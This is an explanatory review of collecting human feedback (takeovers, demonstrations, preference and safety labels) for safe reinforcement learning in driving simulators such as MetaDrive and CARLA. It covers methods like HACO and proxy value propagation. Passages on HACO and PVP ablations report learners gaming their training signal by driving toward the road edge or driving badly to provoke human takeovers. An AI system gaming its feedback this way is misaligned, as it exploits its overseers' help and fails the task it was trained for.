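# Collecting human feedback for safe reinforcement learning in driving simulators

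## Safe reinforcement learning, driving simulators and the kinds of human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the program to make higher scores more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on the harm the program may do. Researchers who apply it to driving work mostly in simulators, and many of them involve people in the training, either to correct the program as it drives or to judge its driving.

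In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a participant sat with hands on a steering wheel and watched a program, the learner, drive a car through simulated traffic. When a crash looked close, the participant pressed a paddle beside the wheel, took over the steering and pedals, and later returned control to the learner. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps. The participant drove for about 8,300 of those steps, a takeover rate of 28 per cent. After training, the learner drove without human help on roads it had not seen in training and reached its destination on 83 per cent of test trips.

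Each step in such a session lasts about a tenth of a second. At every step the learner receives the state, which consists of its speed and heading, its distance from the edges of the road, the direction of the route, and 240 distance readings to surrounding objects, similar to those of a laser scanner. It then outputs an action, which sets the steering, throttle and brake. Training changes the policy, the rule that leads from state to action. The policy is written $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.

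The reward is the number attached to each step. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, the simulator used in these sessions, set a standard reward of one point per metre of progress with a small bonus for speed, 10 points for arriving, and minus 5 for crashing or leaving the road. The reward of a single step is a poor guide to good driving, since a car accelerating towards a parked truck earns well until the moment of impact. The value function therefore adds up everything the learner can expect from a state onwards:

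$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\big]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps after the learner leaves state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways the drive might go. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With the usual setting of 0.99, a five-point crash penalty counts as 3.7 points now if the crash is three seconds ahead, and as a quarter of a point if it is thirty seconds ahead. The related function $Q(s,a)$ gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. In the takeover sessions, the learner never received the simulator's reward. Li and colleagues instead trained it on a proxy value, a learned score that rises for actions like the participant's and falls for actions the participant overrode.

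### Reward, cost and the safety limit

If a crash is only a deduction from reward, enough progress can pay for it. Safe reinforcement learning separates the two. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form of the problem, the constrained Markov decision process:

$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximise } \mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big] \text{ while keeping } \mathbb{E}\big[c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots\big]\le d$$

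Here $c$ is a cost assigned at each step, like the reward, say 1 for every crash and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the limit. A common solution gives the cost a weight $\lambda$ and trains the learner on $r-\lambda c$. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the average cost exceeds $d$ and lowers it when the average is below $d$.

The limit applies to an average, so it allows occasional trips with many crashes. Leaving discounting aside, a learner that collides ten times on one trip in twenty, and never on the others, averages half a crash per trip and satisfies a limit of one. A limit imposed in training also may not hold on new roads. In the MetaDrive benchmark, Li and colleagues gave three algorithms designed for the constrained problem a limit of one, and their average costs on unseen maps were between 1.7 and 1.9. A stricter formulation requires safety at every step, for instance a minimum distance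 from other vehicles. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that this often requires a mechanism outside the learner, such as a filter that stops unsafe actions before they reach the car. A participant ready to take over is somewhat like such a filter, but is limited by human reaction times.

Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal as satisfying the constraints both during training and in deployment, but learners that are similarly safe after training can differ greatly in how safe they were during it. Alongside their sessions with participants, Li and colleagues trained a learner with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and deducted crashes from its reward. The finished policy was about as good as the one the participants had helped to train. Its success rate was 82 per cent, against 83 per cent for the participants' policy, and it crashed 0.73 times per test trip,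 against 0.79. But it had crashed about 2,770 times in training, while the learner with a participant at the wheel had crashed only 30 times.

Much of that gap comes from the length of training, a million steps against 30,000. Per thousand steps the rates are 2.8 crashes and 1, so the participants made training safer chiefly because the learner needed so little of it. (The averages may still flatter the unguarded learner's early phase. In the MetaDrive benchmark, the crashes of a similar learner peaked just when it was improving fastest.)

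All of this assumes that somebody has written down $r$ and $c$. This is hard for driving, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The quality of a drive depends on progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car, and a reward function has to combine all of these into one number. The people affected would weigh these things differently, and their weights vary by region. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a given reward function matches those people's interests. Much of what matters about a drive also becomes clear only at its end, which tempts designers to add hints along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

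Of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 contained such hints. One penalised changing lanes, even though moving over is the right response when a pedestrian near the kerb behaves unpredictably. One check they propose is to compare the risk worth taking under a reward function with the risk people accept. MetaDrive's standard reward does poorly on this check, because a crash loses the reward for five metres of progress plus whatever the rest of the trip would have brought.

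A cost function can be hard to specify, even though nobody disputes that crashes are bad. MetaDrive assigns a cost of 1 to any collision, whether with a traffic cone or a car, and 0 to a near miss. People routinely judge near misses, which is one reason to ask them for feedback.

### Why simulators, and which

Trial and error on this scale is out of the question on a public road. Proximal policy optimisation, another standard algorithm that Li and colleagues tested, produced over 24,000 crashes in a million steps, or about 28 hours of driving at ten steps a second. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) write in *CARLA* that running even one robotic car takes substantial money and staff, and that some situations a driving program must handle, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. Some researchers do train on real vehicles with a person standing by. *From Learning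 to Mastery* (2025), part of this line of work, lists the heavy demands on operators among the obstacles to using the approach widely.

MetaDrive, the simulator in the opening example, gives up realistic graphics to run faster. The learner receives distance readings and route information instead of pictures, and controls steering, acceleration and braking. The software assembles maps from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts, so researchers can generate as many as they like and keep some for testing. The takeover sessions used 50 scenes for training and another 50 for testing. Testing on separate maps matters because when Li and colleagues trained on only a few maps, crashes became rare in training but stayed frequent on new maps. The generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists.

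CARLA has both, in detailed towns with changing weather. In the original set-up, the learner receives camera images and measurements such as speed, and again sets steering, throttle and brake. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained in Town 1, with 2.9 km of road, and tested in Town 2, with 1.4 km, under two kinds of weather left out of training. Later versions added towns, but *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that several studies still concentrate on the first two. CARLA can be displayed on an ordinary screen or, as in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), around the cockpit of a production car.

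The third common choice, highway-env, is much simpler and moves its vehicles with a few lines of geometry. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists ten scenarios, including merging, a roundabout and an intersection without signals. The learner can receive a small table of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, one of several formats described on the *Observations* page. In seven of the ten scenarios, the learner picks from discrete commands. According to the *Actions* page, these are typically to change lane left or right, go faster, go slower or do nothing; direct control of throttle and steering is an option. The documentation doesn't specify separate test roads, so each study has to arrange its own. A person can drive with the arrow keys, but the five commands leave little room to demonstrate how to steer out of a skid.

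### What people can contribute

| Kind of feedback | What the person does | What researchers record | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstration | Drives whole trips without the learner | The view or sensor readings, and the steering, throttle and brake at each step | Before training |
| Takeover | Watches the learner and seizes the controls when its driving looks unsafe or wrong | The state, a flag for the takeover, the person's action and often the action the learner had chosen | Live, during training |
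| Preference label | Compares two recorded stretches of driving and picks the better | Both stretches and the choice | Afterwards, from recordings |
| Safety label | Marks a recorded stretch safe or unsafe | The stretch and the label | Afterwards, from recordings |
| Measured reaction | Rides along or supervises, without giving a deliberate judgement | Bodily signals, matched in time to the drive | Live, during the drive |

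Imitation learning uses full demonstrations instead of a reward, training the policy to reproduce what the person did. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the person's recorded actions as the correct answers. The learner puts nobody at risk while the person drives, but it also learns to neglect whatever the driver chose to neglect. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a person drove through CARLA with a wheel and pedals, kept below 60 km/h and tried to avoid collisions, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so cloning that driving would not teach a policy to stop at red lights.

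The deeper problem with cloning is distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the learner encounters. Good drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of steering away from it. The clone makes a small error, lands in a state the recordings hardly cover, makes a larger error there, and so on until it leaves the road. Li and colleagues recorded an hour of human driving with a 98 per cent success rate, but a policy trained on it by behaviour cloning completed 1 per cent of its test trips. An hour is a small amount of data, however. Dosovitskiy and colleagues collected around 14 hours for their imitation learner, and injected noise during the collection to make the policy more robust.

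Takeovers partly solve this problem, because the learner's own mistakes determine where the participant demonstrates. In one frame from *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), a data set of takeovers in CARLA, the learner had set the steering to −0.16 and the participant corrected it to −0.34. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) store both actions during a takeover and treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the participant is content. This is a strong assumption, and they acknowledge that it depends on participants staying attentive throughout.

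The record of a takeover also does not by itself show why the person intervened. The five licensed students in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) were told to step in when the learner's predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or simply different from what they wanted, so a takeover could reflect a narrowly avoided collision or just a preference.

Labels on recordings can keep preference and safety separate. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses pairs of recorded segments, with a preference for each pair and a safety label for each segment. The preferences stand in for the unknown reward $r$ in the constrained problem, and the safety labels for the unknown cost $c$. An annotator can therefore prefer a brisk overtaking manoeuvre to a timid one and still mark it unsafe. However, labels cannot prevent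 a crash while the learner is driving. Peng and colleagues raise this objection to methods in which people only judge. The objection is strong when the learner must produce the recordings itself, but weaker for the method of Gong and colleagues, which trains entirely on data collected beforehand.

Measured reactions are the least developed kind of feedback in the table. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) cites a preliminary study by Pakdamanian and colleagues that used drivers' physiological data to try to make a car's requests to take over less startling. To train a learner on such data, researchers would still need a rule for converting a driver's startled reaction into a rating of the learner's last action.

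Human participants are scarce for every kind of feedback. Li and colleagues repeated their standard reinforcement learning runs five times and their main takeover experiment three times, but they could run the comparisons with other takeover methods only once, with one participant in each experiment. A software expert, which is a trained or rule-based program that gives feedback in a person's place, removes this constraint. A program can also compute synthetic preference and safety labels from the simulator's own reward and cost.

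Researchers have replaced software experts with people and have also done the reverse. Li and colleagues used a software expert in earlier work, then switched to people and had to change the algorithm because people reacted with a delay. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) started with human participants and built a model of their behaviour to reduce their workload. Swapping one for the other takes little engineering. In the simulator *InterSim* (2026), for example, a human driver and a driving algorithm connect through the same interface and issue the same commands. It is harder to tell whether a learner would turn out the same with either kind of trainer, and much of the evidence on human feedback in driving depends on the answer.

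## The case for people who take over the wheel during training

Researchers who put a participant at the wheel argue that this can solve several problems of reinforcement learning at once. The participant prevents most crashes while the learner is still incompetent, and each takeover shows the right action in a situation the learner was about to mishandle. The participant's behaviour also shows what good driving is, so nobody has to write a reward function. Peng and colleagues treat this last point as a principle, on the grounds that designers want a reward only as a means to the behaviour people prefer, and that what people do is the best evidence of what they prefer.

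Recorded demonstrations also avoid both training crashes and reward functions, so the case for takeovers begins with how badly recordings do on their own.

### Why recordings of good driving fall short

Li and colleagues recorded an hour of human driving, about 36,000 steps. Behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions one at a time, produced a policy with a success rate of only 1 per cent. Two more elaborate methods also did poorly with the same recordings, so copying actions one at a time was not the only problem. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of actions from fixed data and keeps the estimates low for actions missing from the data, reached 11 per cent. Generative adversarial imitation learning reached 13 per cent. It trains a second network to tell the learner's driving from the person's, and trains the learner until the two are hard to distinguish. The learner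 has to drive with nobody to intervene so that its driving can be compared, and it crashed about 3,700 times in training.

Other recordings gave much the same result. Behaviour cloning reached a 7 per cent success rate from 30,000 steps in the experiments of Peng and colleagues, and did not complete a single test trip after 50,000 steps in *From Learning to Mastery*. The policy cloned in the second study crashed 0.12 times per trip, less than any other policy in the comparison. Its average return was only 59, against 353 for the best policy, so it probably crashed less because its trips ended before it met much traffic, rather than because it drove safely.

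All of these data sets are small, since even 50,000 steps is under an hour and a half of driving. The figures show only that an hour or so of demonstrations is not enough. A fairer test gives both approaches the same amount of human effort. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) ran one with a simulated robot arm in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*. Operators recorded 30 complete demonstrations to train a base policy. They then roughly doubled the human data, either with more complete demonstrations or with corrections made while the policy was running. When the task was to thread a rod through a ring, success reached 87 per cent with one operator's corrections and 77 per cent with the extra demonstrations. In a coffee machine task with three operators, it reached 88 per cent with corrections and 65 per cent with demonstrations.

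Both tasks contain bottlenecks, where a small error ruins the attempt, and the operators' corrections cluster around them. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that staying on the road is more forgiving because many different actions will work. The advantage could therefore be smaller in driving.

### Earlier takeover methods

The standard remedy for distribution shift is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner does some or all of the driving, an expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state the car reaches, and the algorithm retrains the policy on all the data collected. This suits a software expert, which can supply an action for any state. A person has to supply actions by steering, and in a common version of DAgger, a weighted coin toss at each step determines whether the car receives the person's action or the learner's.

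Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues argue in *HG-DAgger* that letting a person's commands take effect only some of the time spoils the data. People steer by feeling how the car responds, so the controls seem to lag and drivers overcorrect, much as a pilot can set an aircraft oscillating. In the human-gated version of DAgger, the person decides when to take over, drives without interruption until the car is safe again, and then hands it back. Only the person's actions during these takeovers are added to the training data.

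Kelly and colleagues tested the idea on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres. Each method started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 human steps, and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the DAgger learner became erratic in the later rounds. By the fifth, the coin toss selected the person's action only 44 per cent of the time, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had begun to distort people's steering. They repeated the comparison with a real car among simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and the human-gated policy did neither. They used only five obstacle layouts and treat the result as a reason for further trials, not as proof.

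Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a danger threshold. The learner was a group of neural networks, and the disagreement among them served as a measure of uncertainty. The researchers logged this uncertainty whenever a person took over and derived the threshold from the later entries. When the finished policy started in states above the threshold, it collided about 12 times as often per metre as when it started below.

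Human-gated DAgger discards what the learner does by itself. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argued that the absence of a takeover is also informative. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, labels the learner's uninterrupted driving as good enough, a short stretch around the start of each takeover as bad, and the person's correction as good. With about a minute of human control in total, a learner starting from scratch learned to avoid collisions.

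Mandlekar and colleagues kept the learner's own driving for a different reason. A policy retrained only on corrections can change so much that it makes new mistakes in new places. Their intervention-weighted regression clones both kinds of data, but draws half of every training batch from takeovers, however few there are:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\|\pi(s_I)-a_I\|^2+\|\pi(s_R)-a_R\|^2\big]$$

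Here $(s_I,a_I)$ is a state and action from a takeover, and $(s_R,a_R)$ is a state and action from the learner's own driving. If takeovers make up a tenth of the data, each takeover step counts nine times as much as one of the learner's. In the threading task, human-gated DAgger and an unbalanced version of the method both reached about 75 per cent, while the balanced version reached 87. The balanced version also reached 87 per cent using the corrections collected for human-gated DAgger, so the gain came from how the algorithm used the corrections rather than from better corrections.

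Li and colleagues tried both methods in MetaDrive, each with one participant and after a warm-up on 30,000 recorded steps. Human-gated DAgger reached 4 per cent and intervention-weighted regression 64. In two later comparisons, human-gated DAgger reached 5 and 30 per cent, and intervention-weighted regression 47 and 70. Single runs like these give only a rough idea of the size of the difference, but intervention-weighted regression did better each time. However, it only trains the learner to copy actions, one step at a time, and not to avoid the action that made the participant step in.

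### How HACO turns takeovers into values

Li and colleagues' own method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), does use that rejected action. Write $\pi_n$ for the learner's policy and $\pi_h$ for the participant's, and let $I(s,a)$ be 1 if the participant would override action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The car then follows a mixed behaviour policy:

$$\pi_b(a|s)=\pi_n(a|s)\,\big[1-I(s,a)\big]+\pi_h(a|s)\,G(s)$$

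$G(s)$ is the probability that the learner picks an action the participant rejects. Suppose the learner chooses to brake with probability 0.7 and to accelerate with probability 0.3, and the participant overrides only the acceleration. The car then brakes on the learner's command 70 per cent of the time and does whatever the participant chooses the other 30 per cent. The software records every step, including both the learner's and the participant's actions during a takeover, but it records no reward or safety cost.

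These records train the proxy value $Q$, in two parts. The first part applies only to takeovers:

$$\min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}\big[I(s,a_n)\,\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big)\big]$$

Reducing this difference lowers the value of the learner's action $a_n$ and raises the value of the participant's action $a_h$. Steps without a takeover have $I=0$, so they contribute nothing.

The second part covers every step and uses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the value of one step towards the value of the next. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows. HACO leaves out the reward:

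$$y=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_n(a'|s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the learner would choose there. This target means that a high value at a good correction also raises the value of the steps that led to it.

The term with the logarithm is an entropy bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, which favours learners that vary their actions. With ten possible actions, a learner certain of its choice would get no bonus, while one that chose evenly among all ten would get 2.3 times $\alpha$ per step. Li and colleagues included the bonus because a learner that explores too little seldom reaches the states that the participant's driving has marked as valuable, so those values cannot spread to other states.

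Li and colleagues checked what the proxy value had captured by plotting it for a car placed at different points on a map. Values were low around a merging vehicle and across a lane with traffic cones. Where the learner could pass another vehicle on either side, values were much higher on the right, where the participant usually passed.

The proxy value has a dangerous flaw, however. It describes the mixed policy, with the participant included. A state at the edge of the road can look excellent if somebody always steers away from it in time. HACO therefore charges the learner for causing a takeover, with a cost that depends on the angle between the two actions:

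$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}$$

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. If the learner chose (0.4, 0.5) and the participant (0.5, 0.5), the fraction is $0.45/(0.640\times0.707)=0.994$ and the cost is about 0.006. If the learner chose (0.5, 0.5) and the participant (−0.5, 0.5), steering equally hard the other way, the fraction is 0 and the cost is 1. If the two actions are exactly opposite, the cost is 2.

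The cost depends only on the direction of the actions, not their size. If the participant brakes hard, (0, −1), and the learner brakes lightly, (0, −0.1), the cost is zero, so only the proxy value can train the learner to brake harder. The cost also applies only at the first step of a takeover, so a takeover of fifty steps adds no more cost than one of five.

A further function, $Q^{int}$, adds up expected takeover costs just as an ordinary value function adds up rewards. Training then pushes the policy towards high proxy value, high entropy and low future takeover cost:

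$$\max_{\pi_n}\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a_n)-\alpha\log\pi_n(a_n|s)-Q^{int}(s,a_n)\big]$$

### What HACO achieved, and what broke it

The 50-minute takeover sessions used HACO. The participant drove 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, and the learner reached a success rate of 0.83. It crashed about 30 times in training, while soft actor-critic with crashes deducted from its reward crashed about 2,770 times. The best of the algorithms built for the constrained problem, a version of soft actor-critic with an adjustable weight on crashes, reached a success rate of 0.73 after about 1,840 training crashes. HACO's results also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over three runs, compared with 0.18 over five runs for soft actor-critic with the crash deduction.

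Participants had to intervene less as training went on, but the learner never drove as well as they did. The human drivers in Li and colleagues' recordings crashed 0.16 times per trip, and the finished learner crashed about five times as often. It also drove timidly and often gave way at intersections. Li and colleagues attribute this to the interventions, in which participants typically slowed the car. A learner taught mainly through emergency interventions may pick up the caution people show in them as well as the skill.

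In CARLA, Li and colleagues trained HACO in Town 1 for 8,000 steps, about ten minutes, and tested it in Town 2. It completed 35 per cent of trips, the same as proximal policy optimisation after 500,000 steps, with about a seventh of the safety violations. This supports the claim about efficiency, but the policy still drives poorly, failing on about two trips in three.

When the takeover cost was removed from HACO, the success rate was zero. The learner drove straight for the edge of the road because in training this had reliably made the participant take over, and the participant's actions carried high proxy values. In the tests there was no participant to take over, so the car left the road. The learner had exploited how the algorithm treated human help, rather than a flaw in a written reward function.

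In a second version, every takeover carried a fixed cost of 1, regardless of how the two actions compared. The success rate was again zero, but the learner stayed at its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to the participant's delay in taking over. If the learner drifts towards a parked car and the participant takes over just after it begins to steer away, the fixed cost penalises steering that was already correcting the mistake. The cosine cost would be close to zero, because the participant steers the same way. The fixed cost therefore did not reliably indicate which of the learner's actions had been wrong.

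Each of these versions ran only once, but a different random seed would not easily explain a car that heads for the verge or fails to start. The result of a third variation is less certain. When Li and colleagues asked participants to intervene rarely and drive for longer each time, the success rate fell to 40 per cent. The learner receives a penalty only when a takeover begins, so long takeovers give it few signals about what to avoid. But with a single run, the participant may simply have driven badly that day.

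### Proxy value propagation

Peng and colleagues, who include all three authors of HACO, simplified the method. In proxy value propagation (PVP), the participant's action during a takeover has a value of +1 and the action it replaced a value of −1. Training fits $Q$ to these labels and lets temporal-difference learning fill in the rest:

$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{takeovers}}\big[(Q(s,a_h)-1)^2+(Q(s,a_n)+1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{all steps}}\big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)^2\big]$$

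With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the value of an unlabelled action one step before a +1 moves towards 0.99. If the learner drives well up to that point, the value is about 0.74 three seconds before it and about 0.37 ten seconds before it. A correction lasting a second or two can therefore influence a much longer stretch of driving.

A −1 spreads less. The formula passes back the value of the best next action, so a state from which the participant made a good correction still looks promising from one step earlier. The low value stays attached mainly to the action that the participant rejected. (In practice the learner's own choice stands in for the best next action, so a bad habit does lower the values before it until training removes the habit.)

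Expanding the two squares shows the relation to HACO:

$$(Q_h-1)^2+(Q_n+1)^2=2\,(Q_n-Q_h)+Q_h^2+Q_n^2+2$$

The first term on the right is twice HACO's takeover loss. The squared terms are new and stop the values from growing without limit. This matters most for extreme actions, because participants with a gamepad tend to push the stick all the way, and the learner soon adopts such an action if nothing bounds its value. When Peng and colleagues put the unbounded loss back into PVP in CARLA, the success rate fell from 73 to 27 per cent.

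When Peng and colleagues used +1 and −1 as rewards instead of values, the policy learned nothing useful. Temporal-difference learning on a reward requires the state that follows the action. During a takeover, the car carries out only the participant's action, so the state that would have followed the learner's action is unknown and the −1 can't be used. That leaves only the +1, given for every step the participant drives. At a discount factor of 0.99, permanent human control would be worth 100 points, so the learner drove badly to prompt takeovers. PVP needs no separate takeover penalty because its −1 is assigned directly to the action that prompted the takeover.

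The labels assume that participants are consistent. A reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' paper described a driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The data then contain contradictory rankings of left and right. In PVP, an action labeled +1 half the time and −1 the other half ends up with a value near 0, which loses the information that either side would have been fine.

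PVP also follows intervention-weighted regression in drawing half of each training batch from takeovers and half from the learner's own driving. HACO drew from a single store of data, in which the learner's driving gradually outnumbers the takeovers. Peng and colleagues noticed that some learners could not pull away at the start of a trip, although the participant had shown them how several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so it makes up a tiny share of the data. With equal sampling, the learner trains on these demonstrations more often.

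PVP also removes the random variation in actions that HACO's entropy bonus had encouraged, because participants found a jittery car tiring to supervise. Its learner always takes the action with the highest value. A version of PVP with random variation reached only 20 per cent in CARLA, and participants complained that it veered off too suddenly for them to respond.

| Setting | Steps the participant drove | Total steps | Crashes in training | Success rate |
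|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, steering wheel | 10,300 | 40,000 | 12 | 0.81 |
| MetaDrive, gamepad | 7,400 | 40,000 | 21 | 0.92 |
| MetaDrive, keyboard | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.86 |
| CARLA, steering wheel | 6,600 | 24,000 | not reported | 0.73 |

TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm on which PVP builds, reached 0.70 in MetaDrive after a million steps and about 1,740 crashes. In CARLA, TD3 completed no trips after a million steps, while intervention-weighted regression reached 60 per cent and HACO 40. When Peng and colleagues reran HACO in MetaDrive, it fell far below its original result. They also built a third test from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where PVP learned to drive a route in 16 minutes with 20,000 steps, 1,200 of them from the participant. TD3 needed 300,000 steps for a similar result. Participants rated PVP the least stressful of four takeover methods.

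These figures should be discounted somewhat. Peng and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates the absolute numbers, and they ran the CARLA tests in the town used for training. PVP makes training much safer, but the finished policy isn't clearly safer than its rivals. The policy trained with a keyboard crashed 0.90 times per test trip, and the one trained with a wheel crashed 1.54 times in a single run, while TD3 crashed 0.47 times. Part of the difference may be because a policy that stops early has less time to crash.

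Removing parts of PVP weakened it. Without temporal-difference learning, the success rate in MetaDrive fell to 22 per cent, which fits the idea that a few labels have to inform many unlabelled steps. In CARLA, removing either balanced batches or the learner's own data cut the rate to 33 per cent. The CARLA comparisons aren't quite fair, because the participant drove only 2,800 steps in the run without balancing and 4,200 in the run without the learner's data, against 6,600 with the full method. Less teaching may therefore explain some of the loss.

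Peng and colleagues also tested whether a reward function is dispensable by adding the simulator's reward to PVP. The success rate dropped from 86 to 76 per cent in MetaDrive and from 73 to 47 per cent in CARLA. They suggest that the reward may conflict with what people want. PVP did not need the reward, but participants knew that the task was to reach the destination and how the researchers would calculate success. Somebody still had to define the goal, and participants conveyed it to the learner after being briefed. Briefing people is easier than writing a formula for driving, but they may interpret the briefing differently.

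### What later researchers kept and changed

PVP has become a common starting point. *From Learning to Mastery* replaces its single proxy value for each action with a probability distribution, centred near +1 for the participant's actions and near −1 for the actions they overrode. In MetaDrive, the success rate was 83 per cent, against 80 for PVP, a difference well within the variation between runs. Crashes per test trip fell more clearly, from 0.65 to 0.31, which is also below the 0.47 of the best learner trained on a reward. The weakness of PVP's finished policies may therefore be fixable.

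The researchers then moved to a real vehicle on the campus of Tianjin University. A driver supervised 100,000 steps of training, nearly three hours at ten steps a second. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and rose again at around step 50,000, when the training introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By step 80,000 the vehicle could complete the training route alone, and it later drove a second route it had not trained on. The evidence consists of individual drives without success rates, but it supports the main practical argument for takeovers, which is that a vehicle can't safely learn by trial and error on a real road without a person ready to intervene. In a simulator, where crashes do no harm, takeovers mostly make training faster.

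A few months earlier, in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, the same group (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already accepted a role for rewards because people can set poor examples. A cautious participant stays behind a slow vehicle when overtaking would be better, and a learner that only imitates will do the same. Their learner first trains on takeovers, then trains a second policy on an ordinary reward. The system selects which policy drives using a measure of confidence taken from the predicted distribution of returns. This would address the timidity that HACO's designers noticed, but it requires writing the reward function that takeovers were supposed to replace.

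Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, went the other way and added more imitation. Their version of PVP also clones the participant's corrections directly, which keeps the policy close to human behaviour while the values are still unreliable. A delivery robot with a camera learned to travel down a corridor after 2,000 steps, about seven minutes of supervision. It avoided people walking around it in 90 per cent of 20 trials, and a policy cloned from a similar amount of human driving managed 45 per cent. On an empty corridor the figures were 100 and 25. This is the comparison with equal human effort that the early driving studies lacked, albeit at walking pace and without traffic. (For the accompanying test in MetaDrive, a software expert took the participant's place.)

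*ParkingWorld* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a learner's failures for training rather than only trying to prevent them. The learner practised parking in photorealistic copies of real car parks, and an operator could take over at any time. If the learner failed, the simulator returned the car to an earlier point and the operator showed how to complete the manoeuvre. The algorithm stored each failure with its successful correction and sampled them in pairs. This learner parked successfully in 88.0 per cent of 200 simulated trials, compared with 72.0 per cent for one trained with ordinary takeovers and 68.5 per cent for the initial policy. On a real car, with 20 trials each, the success rates were 80, 65 and 55 per cent.

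Most of the improvement thus came from letting the learner fail and then repairing the failure, which is possible only in a simulator that can rewind. Yu and colleagues treat takeovers as a supplement to reinforcement learning on a reward, and they kept a detailed reward function with separate terms for collisions, overlap with the parking space, getting stuck and wasted time. Performance peaked and then declined as human corrections made up more of the data, which they attribute partly to the coarse commands of a mouse and keyboard.

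Others keep the takeover but try to reduce the person's work. Predictive preference learning, for example, shows participants the path the learner is about to take. *UniIntervene* (2026) goes further by having software respond first. A trained module estimates the value of the learner's actions and tracks the recent trend. If the trend indicates enough risk, the module picks a promising state to return to and overrides the learner with a short recovery manoeuvre. A person takes over only if this doesn't resolve the problem.

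## The case for people who judge driving instead of steering

A participant who supervises a learner from the driver's seat has to watch constantly, react in time and drive well enough to be worth copying. Judging a recording is much easier. Someone who has never held a licence can see that a car pulled out too close to a lorry. Participants can also work through recordings at their own pace, and the learner doesn't have to be running.

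Comparisons also suit many driving decisions. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that the difficulty is often choosing the most appropriate of several feasible manoeuvres. A person may be unable to describe the ideal gap for a merge but still recognise the better of two attempts. Participants can also say separately which drive was better and whether each was safe, whereas a takeover combines these judgements.

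Judgements come too late to prevent a crash, but a simulated crash only wastes computing time, so some researchers let the learner crash and label the results. Gong and colleagues avoid crashes during learning by training on existing recordings, but someone has to produce those recordings. For their study with human labels, they produced them by training a group of policies on different cost functions and saving versions partway through training. So someone still had to write cost functions, and the partly trained policies still had to drive badly in a simulator.

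### How a choice becomes a reward

A preference label covers whole clips, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every step. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward, and do so more reliably the larger the difference:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\exp\left(\sum_{A} r\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_{A} r\right)+\exp\left(\sum_{B} r\right)}$$

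Here $r$ is a neural network's current estimate of the reward at each step. Suppose these estimates add up to 3 for a clip in which the car overtakes smoothly and 2 for one in which it hesitates. The model predicts that a participant will prefer the overtaking clip with probability $20.1/(20.1+7.4)=0.73$. If the participant does, training slightly raises the estimated reward along that clip and lowers it along the other. If the participant prefers the hesitant clip, the adjustment goes the other way and is nearly three times as large, because the model gave that choice a probability of only 0.27. After many such adjustments, the estimate can replace a written reward function.

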